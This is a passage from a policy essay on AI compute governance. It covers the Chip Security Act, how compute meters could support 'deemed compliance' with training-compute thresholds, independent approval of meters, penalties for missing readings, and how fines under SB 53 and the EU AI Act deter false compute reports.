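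The two sides are partly talking about different things. Software such as Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence service can already tell an honest data-centre operator which country its chips are in. It is much less certain that such a check can withstand a skilled smuggler. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* calls location technologies brittle and untested at scale.

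The June text meets much of the industry's objection, because companies could comply through inspections without redesigning any chips. It also lets Commerce waive any requirement that unduly burdens American competitiveness, if other conditions are met and Commerce gives Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed quantitative justification. The industry's concern about trust is harder to resolve by changing the text. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* also warns that badly calibrated chip controls could erode the trust on which America's dominant position depends.

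Foster wants to go further in the new year, with a bill that would require a licence to operate advanced GPUs and verify it before a chip could connect. This would come much closer to a technical control on training, but it would still be a licensing law in which the chip enforces an official's decision.

### When repeal would make sense

Repealing the duty is reasonable only where all four premises hold, and no duty now in force meets that condition. In the most plausible future case, which is narrow, reliable meters would cover every large cluster. A legislature could then stop requiring developers to calculate and submit their own compute totals, because the meter readings would provide that information. It would still have to require someone else to send the readings, as the British government does with employers.

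Even with hardware controls in place, there is reason to keep a legal prohibition on enormous training runs. If the hardware worked perfectly, the prohibition would rarely matter, but keeping it would impose almost no burden. Without it, a developer who defeated the hardware would have broken, at most, a law against tampering, and one who trained on old chips without a meter would have broken no law.

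### What a sound deemed-compliance rule would need

Deemed compliance is more promising, because the duty stays in the statute and applies again if the control fails. The Chip Security Act takes a first step towards relaxing legal requirements where a technical control is in place. The original bill, US Congress' *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025), suggested that better tracking could allow more flexible export controls and larger, faster shipments to partner countries. The June text calls for Commerce to recommend such changes.

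A meter for training compute records everything the chips do, including work that the law leaves out, so it tends to overstate the compute that counts toward a legal threshold. A good rule would therefore accept a low reading as good evidence that a model hasn't crossed the threshold, but wouldn't treat a high reading as proof that it has.

Suppose the threshold is 10^26 operations and an approved meter never reads more than 5% too low. The law could say that a developer has proved its model is below the threshold if its meters show no more than 9.5 × 10^25 operations for all its work since the project began. With the largest allowed error, the true total would be at most 9.5 × 10^25 / 0.95 = 10^26. A start-up could then avoid a legal argument over whether synthetic data and abandoned runs count. A large company would exceed the meter limit within weeks just by serving its customers, so it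 would have to submit an itemised account.

The developer would still have to declare whether it started from an existing model, used data generated on somebody else's chips, or used any chips without a meter, because its meters can't show any of this. A developer that makes a false declaration should lose the protection and face a penalty.

The protection should also cover only what the meter measures. A developer with an approved meter would be treated as having shown its compute total, but would still have to report incidents and assess risks. Otherwise a company could satisfy a duty to test its model for biological dangers by installing a compute meter.

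An independent party should test the meter before the authority approves it. American regulators let the makers of truck logging devices certify their own products, and have had to remove many of them from the approved list. When a device is removed, trucking companies usually have up to 60 days to replace it and keep paper logs in the meantime. A compute rule could include a similar fallback for meters that prove unreliable. The authority would withdraw its approval, developers would go back to ordinary reports, and no developer would be punished for having relied on the meter in good faith.

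The authority should approve any method that passes a published test, so that one chip maker doesn't control the only way to comply. CSET's researchers recommend much the same for location checks. Developers with older chips would also need another way to comply, such as an audit of their records.

The Acid Rain Program suggests what to do about missing readings, which is to assume the worst unless the operator can prove otherwise. If a cluster of 10,000 H100s lost its readings for three days, the rule would add the most it could have performed at its peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second for each chip:

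10,000 × 10^15 × 259,200 seconds ≈ 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP

For most projects that would be a tolerable penalty for an honest fault, and it would remove any reason to let the meter fail.

Courts should be able to review the approval of a device. The June text of the Chip Security Act would exempt its provisions from ordinary judicial review, as export controls already are. That may be defensible for anti-smuggling measures that involve secret intelligence. But if the same exemption covered a rule about who has complied with AI safety law, competitors and the public would have almost no way to challenge the approval of a bad device.

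### What a check is worth

Using a technical control to check developers' reports needs the least new law and no new hardware, because cloud records already exist. How much it achieves depends on the penalty for a false report.

Suppose a company with annual turnover of $10 billion considers understating its compute, and the authority has a 5% chance of finding out without a check and an 80% chance with one. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation under SB 53 and 3% of turnover under the AI Act, which would be $300 million for this company. The expected penalty is the chance of discovery multiplied by the maximum fine.

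| | Without a check | With a check |
|---|---|---|
| California, $1 million fine | $50,000 | $800,000 |
| EU, $300 million fine | $15 million | $240 million |

Even with better checking, California's fine is small next to the $70 million that Heim and Koessler estimated for a run of 10^26 operations, although a company would also have to consider its reputation. With the same cloud records, the EU's penalty would be more than three times the cost of the run. On these figures, California would gain much more from raising its fine to the European level than from checking every report while keeping its current fine.
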